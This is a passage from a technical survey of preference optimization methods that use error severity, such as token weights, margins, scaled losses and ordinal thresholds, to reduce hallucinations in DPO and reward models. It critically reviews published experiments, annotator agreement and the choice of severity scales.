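A more direct way to protect correct text is to give each token its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t a_t\,u_t(y_w) - \sum_t b_t\,u_t(y_l)\Big]\Big).$$

Setting all weights to 1 gives plain DPO. Setting every $a_t$ to 1 and every $b_t$ to $S$ gives HSA-DPO.

Suppose a rejected description has five sentences of 12 tokens each, and the only error is the three-token phrase "and a child." The table shows the initial gradient factors ($\beta b_t/2$, with $\beta = 0.1$) summed separately over the three wrong tokens and the 57 correct ones.

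| Weights in the rejected response | Wrong tokens | Correct tokens | Share on wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere (plain DPO) | 0.15 | 2.85 | 5% |
| 3 everywhere | 0.45 | 8.55 | 5% |
| 0.6 everywhere (average severity) | 0.09 | 1.71 | 5% |
| 3 on the wrong phrase, 0.1 elsewhere | 0.45 | 0.29 | 61% |

A severity coefficient changes the total penalty but not how it is divided between correct and incorrect tokens. The chosen response's gradient offsets part of the penalty on correct tokens, so these sums overstate the damage from plain DPO. With a coefficient of 3, the gradient offsets a smaller share of that penalty.

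When tokens are weighted, the weighted sum of token log-ratios is no longer the log-ratio of two probability distributions over whole responses. The derivation of DPO therefore doesn't carry over exactly, even if the two responses have the same total weight.

*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test on a model that wrote about chest X-rays and often referred to earlier scans it had not been given. GPT-4 went through about 20,000 real reports, marked the lines that mentioned earlier exams, and rewrote or deleted them. The edited report became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. Tokens in the marked or rewritten lines had weight 1, and all other tokens, in both responses, had weight $\gamma$.

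| | Lines per report that mention an earlier exam | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1.34 | 64% |
| $\gamma = 1$ (plain DPO) | 0.42 | 64% |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 85% |
| $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 70% |

The first column comes from a keyword search over 1,383 reports, and the second from radiologists' review of 33. Major errors did not become rarer as $\gamma$ fell, though they should have if penalizing correct lines did much harm. One likely reason is that the unmarked lines were identical in both reports, so plain DPO already canceled much of their effect. The labels were also noisy, since GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references in the training reports. Banerjee and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint separately for each setting, so the models may have trained for different lengths of time. The radiologists reviewed too few reports to show whether $\gamma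 = 0.5$ made the model less accurate.

### Finding the wrong words automatically

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, find harmful penalties without labeling errors. For each token in a rejected response, they compute the gradient that would make it more probable. They compare this with the gradient for the paired chosen response and with the average gradient over all chosen responses, and keep the larger dot product, $s_t$. If $s_t$ is high, penalizing the token would work against the chosen text. The weight is

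$$b_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right),$$

and tokens in the chosen response keep weight 1. In their examples, the word "acid" has a low weight where a rejected answer uses it correctly and a high weight where it doesn't. The first tokens of an error tend to have higher weights than the tokens that merely complete it.

Dutulescu and colleagues describe weights between 0 and 1, but the fraction in the formula lies between −1 and 1, so the weights can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. Even if the formula gave "and a child" the highest weight and every other token the lowest, the wrong phrase would receive 12.5% of the penalty in the 60-token example. The average weight is 0.489, so the method also lowers the penalty on the whole response.

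To separate these effects, they trained OLMo-3-7B with a uniform weight of 0.489 and with random weights between 0 and 1. All three runs used $\beta = 0.002$, a setting at which the model trained with plain DPO lost almost all its ability. The scores are percentages.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 tests | HumanEval+ (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 | 62.4 |
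| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 |

A constant coefficient below 1 was enough to prevent the collapse. Choosing the weights token by token added 2.1 points, more than half of which came from HumanEval+. Right and wrong programs share a lot of syntax, so one would expect the largest benefit there. The random weights varied more widely than the real ones, so shuffling the real weights within each response would have been a better control.

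At the usual $\beta = 0.1$, the method averaged 42.0 against 41.0 for plain DPO, but its learning rate was five times as high. When both methods used the same learning rate, they performed similarly at high values of $\beta$ and differed clearly only at 0.01 and below. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a full training run, although the same weights can be reused for many runs.

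Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, ask the reference model which response is better and weight each token in the pair by how strongly the model's one-token verdict attends to it. They do this with the responses in both orders and average the results. Each response's weights average 1, so some tokens count for more than in plain DPO and others for less. In one of their models, the most heavily weighted token in a rejected response typically counts nearly 30 times as much as the average token.

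A token with high attention isn't necessarily wrong. Many of the tokens with the highest average weights are words such as "True," "No" and "Neutral," which are often the whole answer to a question but are of little use for finding errors in a description. The method beat SimPO by up to 4 percentage points on AlpacaEval, which supports using the weights as a guide to what decides a general preference. But AlpacaEval doesn't measure whether the weights fall on factual errors.

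### Combining location and severity

Locating an error identifies which words to discourage, but the error must also be graded to show how much it matters. The radiology weights treat every unwanted line alike. *GAW-PO* divides by the largest score in each response, and the attention weights have the same average in every response, so neither method preserves a difference in severity between responses. For example, "blue" and "and a child" could have the same weights in their respective captions.

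Severity grading covers some errors that token weights on the rejected response miss. A summary of a patient's record that leaves out a dangerous allergy contains no wrong word to penalize, but a grader can still give it the highest severity. Token weights could target this omission only by weighting the words in the chosen response that mention the allergy.

HSA-DPO's detector scores each sentence, so its data contain both kinds of information, but the loss uses only the average score. Using each sentence's score as the weight for its tokens would preserve the error's location. In the 60-token example, the sentence with the child would have weight 3 and the other four sentences weight 0. The wrong phrase would be penalized as strongly as with a coefficient of 3 on the whole response, but it would receive 25% of the total penalty instead of 5%.

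With these weights, correct sentences that both descriptions share would no longer cancel if the chosen response kept weight 1 throughout. The model could then lower the loss by making those sentences more probable, without learning anything about the child. A developer could avoid this by giving shared text low weights in both responses, as in the radiology study, and multiplying the whole loss by the severity score. The shared opening would then cancel again, and the invented child would still start with three times the penalty of the wrong color.

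## Experiments that compare ways of using severity

Token weights that keep both the location and the severity of an error are still a proposal. A few groups have compared simpler methods directly by training the same model with severity or preference strength in different parts of the loss. They found mostly small differences, and in several cases the runs also differed in other ways.

### Rejected-side weighting and a margin on image descriptions

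Alqahtani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in four ways, starting from the 8,386 preference pairs that Xiao and colleagues released with HSA-DPO. Two runs used the pairs unchanged, one with plain DPO and one with HSA-DPO's rejected-side weighting. The other two runs used a severity margin on edited data. To edit the data, two language models judged each pair, LLaVA-1.5-7B rewrote chosen responses that both judges had turned down, and a third model selected which rewrites to keep. The judges' prompts contained only instructions for one of these two runs, and also included two worked examples for the other. All four runs trained for one epoch with $\beta = 0.1$.

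| | Before training | Plain DPO | Rejected-side weighting | Margin, no examples for judges | Margin, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object (%) | 53.00 | 37.67 | 38.00 | 36.00 | 40.33 |
| Object HalBench: mentioned objects that are invented (%) | 15.72 | 11.98 | 11.74 | 10.41 | 12.81 |
| AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination (%) | 35.90 | 25.20 | 25.10 | 25.50 | 26.90 |
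| AMBER: coverage (%) | 51.70 | 49.90 | 50.00 | 49.60 | 50.40 |
| POPE: F1 | 84.18 | 83.88 | 83.91 | 83.87 | – |

All five figures in the first row are multiples of 1/300, which fits a benchmark with 300 prompts. The scores of 13.00 and 16.33 in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) also fit. With 300 prompts, the row corresponds to 159, 113, 114, 108 and 121 faulty descriptions, so plain DPO and rejected-side weighting differ by one description. They also differ by about one description on AMBER, which has about 1,000 images.

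None of the four training methods is clearly better than another. The largest difference between any two trained models is 4.3 percentage points on Object HalBench and 1.8 on AMBER. The standard error of a difference between two models is about 4 points on Object HalBench and 2 on AMBER, if one treats the descriptions as independent samples.

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, and its F1 score combines precision and recall. After training, the models' yes answers were correct slightly more often (precision rose from 89.9% to between 90.3% and 90.7%), but the models recognized fewer of the objects that were there (recall fell from 79.1% to about 78.2%). Coverage on AMBER also fell. Some of the drop in hallucination may therefore come from greater caution, and the severity-aware losses did not noticeably change this tradeoff.

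The comparison between plain DPO and rejected-side weighting is the cleaner part of the experiment because both runs used the same pairs and settings, except for the coefficient on the rejected response. The result gives no sign of a benefit from weighting, but with only one run of each, it doesn't rule out a benefit of a few points.

### How small the margin was

The margin runs used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\Delta - \lambda S/3\,]\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.5,\; \beta = 0.1.$$

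The margin here is inside the brackets, so $\beta$ shrinks it by a factor of ten. The table shows what remains.

| | $S = 1$ | $S = 2$ | $S = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gap required | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Shift in the scaled gap | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| Gradient relative to plain DPO, at a gap of 0 | 1.008 | 1.017 | 1.025 |
| Gradient relative to plain DPO, at very large gaps | 1.017 | 1.034 | 1.051 |

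At the start of training, the gradient factor for a major error is 1.7% larger than for a minor one, and the difference never exceeds 3.4%. Weighting each pair by its severity score would make the factor for the major error 200% larger. For the invented child, the loss requires an extra half unit of separation, while an ordinary DPO run may separate a pair by 10 units or more. The margin of 3 used as an example in an earlier section is 60 times as large as this one.

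The two margin runs were in effect plain DPO on edited data. When the judges had no examples, judging and rewriting removed 324 pairs and changed the chosen response in 244. When the judges had two examples, these steps removed 512 pairs and changed the chosen response in 746. At 32 pairs per update, the runs had about 252 and 246 updates, compared with 262 for plain DPO.

The two margin runs also differ from each other by 13 faulty descriptions on Object HalBench, although they use the same loss. They differ from plain DPO by only 5 and 8. The edited data or chance must explain most of these differences, since such a small margin could hardly have caused them. Alqahtani and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the loss. It provides almost no evidence about whether a larger severity margin would help.

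### Comparison with the original HSA-DPO result

On LLaVA-1.5, rejected-side weighting (HSA-DPO) produced about four fewer faulty descriptions in 300 than plain DPO in the original experiment, and one more in the rerun. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance, so the results don't contradict each other. Across both experiments, plain DPO produced 133 faulty descriptions out of 600 and HSA-DPO produced 130.

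The setups also differed in ways that could matter. Xiao and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for two passes, using rejected responses from that same model. Alqahtani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass, using rejected responses from a larger model.

Training also had a much weaker effect in the rerun, where plain DPO eliminated 29% of the faulty descriptions, compared with 86% in the original experiment. When training changes a model less, any difference between two losses is harder to detect. A fair replication would first have to reproduce the large improvement from plain DPO and then add the severity scores.

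### Weights and margins in reward models

A comparison from 2024 tested a weight against a margin on the same human labels, but mainly for reward models. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators mark the chosen response as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). These labels measure preference strength, with some severity mixed in, since the guidelines called for "much better" when one answer was correct and the other was not. With $\delta$ for the difference between the two responses' rewards and $m$ for the label, the three losses were

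$$\text{plain: } -\log\sigma(\delta), \qquad \text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\delta - m), \qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(\delta).$$

The reward models were based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and trained on 6,766 pairs. One set of runs started from the language model itself ("from scratch"), and the other started from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

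| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model trained on ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best in both cases. In the second row, it was the only loss to improve on the starting model, which already scored 93.0. More than half of the labels were 2 or 3, so the scaled loss was larger on average. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, which should cancel most of the advantage of that larger size.

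The evidence is modest because the experiments report one result per setting and use RewardBench scores to choose among saved checkpoints. The overall figures also combine large gains in some categories with large losses in others. In training from scratch, the margin raised accuracy on safety by 4.1 points and lowered it on reasoning by 3.1, while the scaled loss gained 3.2 points on difficult chat comparisons and lost 1.9 on reasoning.

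To explain the result, they calculated each loss for correct and incorrect predictions. The table gives their figures for a pair marked "much better" ($m = 3$) and the size of the gradient with respect to $\delta$, which follows from the formulas.

| | $\delta = 3$ (correct) | $\delta = 1$ (correct) | $\delta = -1$ (wrong) | $\delta = -3$ (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, plain | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 3.05 |
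| Loss, margin | 0.69 | 2.13 | 4.02 | 6.00 |
| Loss, scaled | 0.15 | 0.94 | 3.94 | 9.15 |
| Gradient, plain | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Gradient, margin | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, scaled | 0.14 | 0.81 | 2.19 | 2.86 |

The gradient from a pair's margin loss always widens the gap between the two responses in the right direction, so a pair that the model ranks correctly can't itself drive the model away from correct predictions. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the margin loss of 2.13 on one such pair could do so.

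The gradients suggest a better explanation, which is that the margin directs much of the training at pairs whose order is already right. With the margin, the gradient for a correctly ranked pair with $\delta = 1$ is 88% as large as for a badly misranked pair with $\delta = -3$. With the scaled loss, it is 28% as large, the same as in plain training. RewardBench checks only the order, so widening the gap in correctly ranked pairs can't improve the score directly, and it may draw training away from pairs that are still wrong.

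A margin can help a reward model, though. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares training a 7-billion-parameter model on role-playing conversations with and without a margin. The margin raised accuracy on pairs from 70.4% to 71.0%, and from 73.8% to 75.3% when the training data also included general conversations. The comparison didn't include a scaled version, so it doesn't show whether a weight would have done better.

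### Why the result may not carry over to DPO

A reward model only has to rank two responses correctly, while a model trained with DPO has to write good ones. How often it describes a child who isn't in the photograph depends on how probable such captions are, not just on whether a correct caption is more probable. Widening a gap that already has the right sign can therefore be useful in DPO, and this is a reason to favor the margin.

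Widening the gap in DPO also risks likelihood displacement. A reward model doesn't have this problem because its scores don't have to add up to 1.

The units differ as well, because the gap that a margin requires in DPO also depends on $\beta$. The same label can therefore require a moderate gap in one setting and an extreme gap in the other.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the DPO versions of all three losses, on the same preference data:

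| | Plain DPO | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 8.66 | 8.58 | 8.74 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | 40.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 52.8 | 52.6 | 52.9 |
| $\beta$ selected in tuning | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

They describe the scaled version as the best, but the differences are too small to support a ranking. The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.7 points, and the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend about 2.7 points either way. The advantage that the scaled loss had in reward models didn't clearly reappear here.

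The selected values of $\beta$ make the comparison harder to interpret. At $\beta = 0.001$, even a gap of 100 is only 0.1 after scaling, so the margin's gradient factor stays close to $\beta\sigma(m)$. For labels of 1, 2 and 3, $\sigma(m)$ is 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The margin therefore acts almost like a fixed pair weight that gives the strongest preferences 1.3 times the emphasis of the weakest, compared with 3 times in the scaled version. Plain DPO also used a different $\beta$, so these runs don't isolate the effect of using preference strength.

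### Weights and margins within DPO

The study of limb-motion captions by Wang, Li and colleagues, whose pair weight was described earlier, offers a more informative comparison. They trained three models with the weight alone, a margin alone, both, or neither. For an error of severity $\Delta S$ between 0.5 and 2, the weight is $1 + 0.1\,\Delta S$ and the margin is $0.2\,\Delta S$.

These settings happen to be closely matched. At a gap of zero, the margin multiplies the plain DPO gradient by $2\sigma(0.2\,\Delta S)$, or approximately $1 + 0.1\,\Delta S$. Both methods therefore initially multiply the gradient by 1.05 for the mildest errors and 1.20 for invented actions. Later, the margin's multiplier for invented actions rises toward $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$. Any difference in results should come mostly from this later stage.

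The table gives the overall score for each version and, in parentheses, the points lost to false claims.

| Model | Plain DPO | Weight only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.04 (13.01) | 12.29 (12.71) | 13.20 (12.24) | 14.06 (11.76) |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.66 (9.20) | 19.93 (9.49) | 20.07 (9.75) | 23.06 (7.46) |
| LLaVA-2-8B | 22.69 (6.46) | 23.77 (5.20) | 24.55 (6.08) | 25.40 (6.37) |

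Using severity as a margin scored higher than using it as a weight on all three models, by 0.91 points on Qwen2.5, 0.78 on LLaVA-2 and 0.14 on Qwen3. Plain DPO scores had standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.31 across three training runs, so the margin's lead is convincing on Qwen2.5 and LLaVA-2 but not on Qwen3.

The figures in parentheses measure more directly what severity weighting is supposed to improve, but they are less consistent. On Qwen3, the margin alone increased the points lost to false claims. On LLaVA-2, the weight alone reduced them the most, and adding the margin undid nearly all of that reduction. Much of the margin's higher score on these two models comes from more correct content rather than fewer or milder errors.

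On Qwen3, the combined method gains 3.40 points over plain DPO, five times the sum of the gains from using its components separately. Nearly 90% of its lead over the margin-only version comes from questions about posture, where the score rose from 37.04 to 43.69. On questions about actions, the score rose only from 8.76 to 9.30. The rejected captions contained errors about actions, so it's unclear how using the severity of those errors would have improved the posture score.

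Every margin in this experiment is positive, so the margin, like the weight, strengthens the preference loss for all pairs. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more controls to separate the effect of the severity scores from this general strengthening. One such control would be a constant margin equal to the average severity margin.

Khorasani and colleagues provide another comparison on identical pairs, using human preference-strength labels of 1 to 3 from HelpSteer3. Each model trained for 150 updates with one random seed and $\beta = 0.05$. One baseline used the label itself as the margin. Another, listed as ODPO, used 0.75 times the label and left out ODPO's usual logarithm, so the two differ only in the size of the margin. A third, MMPO, turns the label into a target probability, which puts the ideal scaled gap at 2.2 for the weakest preferences and 6.6 for the strongest.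 A reward model compared the responses with those of plain DPO on 800 prompts:

| Use of the strength label | Win rate, 1B model | Win rate, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Margin equal to the label | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |
| Margin of 0.75 times the label | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
| Target probability | 49.1% (45.8–52.4) | 45.8% (42.4–49.2) |

The 95% intervals in parentheses reflect the choice of prompts but not variation between training runs. Only the larger margin on the 8B model shows a benefit, and the target probability did worse than plain DPO on the same model. The margins here have modest effects even though they are at least 15 times as large as those of Alqahtani and colleagues.

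None of these baselines uses a constant margin. Chittepu and colleagues did test one, and it had a lower win rate against plain DPO than a margin equal to the score difference. This is some evidence that a graded margin works better than a constant one, but the scores measured general preference strength rather than error severity.

### A clean test of severity scores

A controlled test could use the 8,386 released pairs in every run, without rewriting them, and keep their order, the starting model, $\beta$ and the number of updates the same. Training should last long enough for plain DPO to reduce hallucination substantially, as it did in the original HSA-DPO experiment.

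A comparison between a weight and a margin also needs settings of similar strength. Choosing the weight $w = 2\sigma(m)$ gives each pair the same first step with either method. This restricts how strongly the weight can favor severe errors. If the margin is $m = aS$, the ratio between the initial gradient factors for a major and a minor error is

$$\frac{\sigma(3a)}{\sigma(a)} \le \frac{4}{3},$$

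with equality at $a = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. The matching weights for minor, moderate and major errors are then 1.33, 1.60 and 1.78. In the formula of Alqahtani and colleagues, this margin would require $\lambda \approx 21$ instead of 0.5. A separate run could test steeper weights, such as 1, 2 and 3, which no margin of this form can match at the start.

Each method also needs a baseline with the same average strength. Dividing the weights by their mean makes them average 1, so plain DPO can be the baseline for weighting. A severity margin needs a run with a constant margin equal to its mean, and a rejected-side coefficient needs a run with a constant coefficient equal to the average severity.

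Each method should then be run again with the severity scores shuffled among pairs, similar to the reassigned weights in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* Shuffling only among descriptions of similar length would be better than shuffling freely, because long descriptions tend to have lower average severity, and a free shuffle would remove the scores' connection with length as well as with severity.

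The experiments compare nine settings: plain DPO, two with weights, three with margins and three with rejected-side coefficients. Five random seeds per setting make 45 training runs, which would take less than 900 GPU-hours in total if each used as much compute as the original HSA-DPO training. Evaluation is more demanding. If about 37% of descriptions contain an error and descriptions are treated as independent, roughly 9,000 descriptions per model are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 percentage points. Using the same prompts for all models would lower that number.

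The main results should be the numbers of minor, moderate and major errors per 100 descriptions, along with the number of correct details, so that a model can't do well just by including fewer details. People or a model not involved in producing the training scores should grade the errors without knowing which method produced each description. If severity scores work as intended, training with the real scores should reduce major errors more than training with shuffled ones, even if minor errors become somewhat more common.

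## How reliable and well calibrated severity scores are

Shuffling severity scores among pairs would show whether the real scores help training, but if they don't help, it wouldn't show what is wrong with them. Suppose a grader gives the invented child 3 points and the blue bicycle 1. The order could be wrong, because other people may not consider the invented child the worse error. The spacing could also be wrong, because the child may be twice or twenty times as bad rather than three times. Even if everyone agrees on both, the score may not reflect how much the error harms someone who relies on the caption.

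### What each loss needs from the score

Very few methods get by with the order alone. One is the method of Chittepu and colleagues, who ask annotators only which of two preferences is stronger. The other losses use the numbers themselves, but in different ways:

| Where the score enters | Effect of doubling every score | Effect of adding 1 to every score |
|---|---|---|
| Pair weight | Little, like a higher learning rate | Major errors count 2 times as much as minor ones, not 3 times |
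| Signed margin | Doubles the required separation | None, because only the difference between two scores matters |
| Temperature proportional to the score | Same as doubling the shared $\beta$ | Ratio falls from 3 to 2 |
| Rejected-side coefficient | A minor error no longer gets plain DPO | A minor error no longer gets plain DPO |

A pair weight requires severity scores with correct ratios, while a signed margin requires correct differences and a conversion from points to units of reward. The rejected-side coefficient is the most demanding because it requires correct absolute values, so it matters whether the sentence scores of Xiao and colleagues started at 0 or 1.

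### What human agreement figures measure

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues published agreement figures for HelpSteer2-Preference. Three to five annotators compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The measure of agreement is the quadratic-weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}},$$

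where disagreement is the squared distance between two grades. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The raw annotations had a kappa of 0.489. For each pair, the researchers then kept only the three most similar annotations, and they dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three spanned more than two points. That raised kappa to 0.843. Finally, they removed the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, and kappa reached 0.878.

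These steps discard disagreement, so the higher figures describe the cleaned dataset, not the annotators. Keeping the three most similar grades would raise kappa even if people had graded at random. Under this rule, a pair with grades of −3, 3, 3 and 3 enters the training data as a unanimous "much better," although one of the four annotators thought it much worse. Grades of −1, −1 and 1 average to about zero, so the filters drop that pair. They remove about 30% of the pairs in total, and these may be the cases that most need attention when grading severity, such as the dark shape that some annotators take for a child.

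A high kappa on this scale is also weak evidence that annotators agree on strength. Suppose two annotators always agree on which response is better but pick the strength (1, 2 or 3) at random. Their average squared disagreement is 4/3. If they picked the direction at random too, it would be 28/3. Kappa is therefore $1 - 1/7 \approx 0.86$, between the two filtered figures, even though the annotators agree on strength only by chance. (Software that treats −1 and 1 as neighboring grades, since the scale has no zero, would give 0.77.) Computing kappa on the strengths alone, for pairs where the annotators agree on the direction, would be a useful check.

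Helpfulness ratings also provide evidence that the preference strengths are meaningful. The annotators rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the two responses' ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of strong preferences and by 1 point in 58.0% of slight ones. But the same people supplied both the strengths and the ratings, so this shows consistency more than independent agreement.

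Two people can also rank errors identically but use different parts of the scale, one giving mostly 1s and 2s and the other mostly 3s and 4s. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) therefore looks at how strongly a rater's scores respond to severity. In one of its datasets, crowd workers rated the harm of AI-generated images from 0 to 4, and trained raters judged the same images safe or unsafe. If a reliable rater rarely gives high scores, those scores would be easy to correct, but most pipelines just average them with the other raters' scores, which leaves the difference in the data.

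### How well models reproduce human grades

Xiao and colleagues built a test set, MFHaluBench, in which people marked the false segments of model responses and gave each a severity score. Their detector found the false segments with an F1 score of 88.2% and identified the type of error correctly 74.3% of the time. They report no comparison between the detector's severity scores and the human ones, even though the HSA-DPO loss uses the detector's scores. Alqahtani and colleagues reused the released scores without a human audit, and their judges approved or rejected pairs but did not regrade the errors.

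GPT-4V did worse on the same test. Given two examples, it caught 98.7% of the false segments, but only 59.7% of the segments it flagged were actually false. The severity evaluation is also circular, because GPT-4V graded part of the data that trained the detector and later rated the severity of the trained models' remaining errors. If GPT-4 and GPT-4V both overrate some kind of error, HSA-DPO gives that kind too much weight in training, and the final grader then gives it too much credit for removing those errors. Plain DPO trained on the same pairs but didn't use the scores, so a shared bias would favor HSA-DPO in the comparison of average severity (0.60 against 0.65). Object HalBench and AMBER don't depend on GPT-4V's severity grades, but they count every invented object equally, so they can't test the severity scores.

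More recent models have been compared with human severity labels on other tasks. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 500 English translations of Pali texts as valid, minor error or major error. The panel matched the author's labels 72.4% of the time, with an unweighted kappa of 0.559. The published totals are enough to reconstruct the full table. The last column gives the average weight each group would receive if the panel's valid, minor error and major error labels had weights of 0, 1 and 3.

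| Author's label | Panel: valid | Panel: minor | Panel: major | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (310) | 208 | 96 | 6 | 0.37 |
| Minor error (99) | 4 | 69 | 26 | 1.48 |
| Major error (91) | 1 | 5 | 85 | 2.86 |

The panel missed few major errors, but it labeled many acceptable translations as minor errors and about a quarter of the minor errors as major. As a result, a major error gets only 1.9 times the weight of a minor one, although the scale sets the ratio at 3. A developer who wants a true ratio of 3 would have to use a steeper scale or correct the labels first.

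Severity weighting also reduces the influence of false alarms. Of the 287 translations that the panel flagged, the author considered 102 (36%) valid. With weights of 1 for minor errors and 3 for major ones, those false alarms make up only 22% of the total weight, because the panel's "major" labels are much more reliable than its "minor" ones.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), a study of the same kind of translation, a panel of three models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen passed many minor errors as valid. On 300 translations, its kappa was 0.422 for the three levels but 0.649 for whether an error was major. It never labeled a valid translation a major error, or a major error valid. Both panels thus disagreed with the reference labels mostly between neighboring levels. Those labels came from one author in each study, so some of the disagreements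 may be reasonable differences of opinion. For comparison, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas between 0.59 and 0.88 in ten studies of model judges and medical experts, most of which concern other kinds of labels.

A finer scale makes agreement harder. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Jason Wang (2026) graded factual errors from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. Three people scored 519 responses, and model judges scored a much larger set. He measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between responses rather than differences between raters or random error. It was 0.66 for one person and 0.85 for the average of three people, compared with 0.374 for one model and 0.545 for the average of two models. By the same calculation, the average of three models would be about as reliable as one person.

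The true difference is probably smaller, because the human sample deliberately covered all levels of severity, and a wider spread raises this measure even if the raters are no more careful. The models' average scores also ranked responses much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but the models were less well calibrated. In an audit, 33.5% of their scores of 2.0 were too high, compared with 13.7% for people, and they scored serious and very serious errors closer together than people did. This compression matters more than occasional ranking errors when the loss uses the scores themselves.

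### How the choice of scale moves the weight

Even if raters agreed perfectly on which errors are minor, moderate and major, developers would still have to decide how many points each level deserves. *Beyond Binary Preferences: A Principled Framework for Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the numbers that developers have set by hand. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for Llama 2, and HelpSteer2-Preference used weights of 3, 2 and 1. Developers could just as easily choose a steeper scale, such as 10, 3 and 1.

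The table shows the share of total weight that major errors would carry if each scale were used to weight pairs. The first dataset has 60% minor, 30% moderate and 10% major errors, and the second has 30%, 30% and 40%. The scale that ends in 0 needs a fourth level, so half of the minor errors count as negligible on that scale.

| Weights | 10% major errors | 40% major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 40% |
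| 3-2-1 | 20% | 57% |
| 3-2-1-0 | 25% | 62% |
| 10-3-1 | 40% | 77% |

The choice of scale can double the influence of major errors in the first dataset, from 20% to 40%, even when the labels stay the same. The agreement figures above don't help to choose between these scales, because the levels are in the same order on every scale.

A severity scale also has a different effect when its values are used as margins instead of weights. With margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, major errors in the first dataset start with 13% of the total gradient factor, barely more than with plain DPO. If all gaps widen equally, their share rises toward 38%. This happens because a margin of $m$ eventually acts like a weight of $e^m$, which turns the scale into roughly 20-7-3-1. A margin of 10 would eventually act like a weight of 22,000, so the steeper scale is hardly usable for margins without rescaling.

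Machine translation has had the same problem for longer, because professional evaluators already assign points to minor, major and critical errors. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) used such errors as rewards for individual words in reinforcement learning. It found the standard points unsatisfactory for training and introduced a new set. Points that work well for comparing finished translations may be a poor training signal, so a developer can't assume that an established scale will suit training.

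The number of severity levels can also affect results. Jason Wang ranked language models by how quickly their errors become less frequent as severity rises. When he merged his nine levels into seven, the new ranking's correlation with the original was only 0.43, and with five levels it was 0.16. A three-level rubric could therefore hide real differences among severe errors, or the finer distinctions could be partly noise.

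### Learning the thresholds from data

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margin and scaled losses have no underlying account of how people assign grades. Nothing in either loss says how likely an annotator is to choose "better" over "much better," so developers have to guess the numbers and guess again whenever the grades change. Their alternative is ordinal regression, an established method for ordered categories. It assumes that annotators perceive the reward difference $s$ between two responses with some noise, and that thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ separate the grades:

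$$P(\text{grade} \ge k) = \sigma(s - \zeta_k), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3.$$

In the symmetric version, the thresholds for preferring the other response are $-\zeta_1$, $-\zeta_2$ and $-\zeta_3$, and a reward difference between $-\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_1$ corresponds to a tie. Training fits the thresholds and the reward model together by maximizing the probability of the recorded grades.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the reward difference is 2. The probability of "much better" (grade 3) is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. The probability of at least "better" (grade 2) is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, so the probability of exactly "better" is $0.62 - 0.27 = 0.35$. The probability of "slightly better" is 0.20, that of a tie is 0.11, and the remaining 0.08 is the probability of grades that favor the other response.

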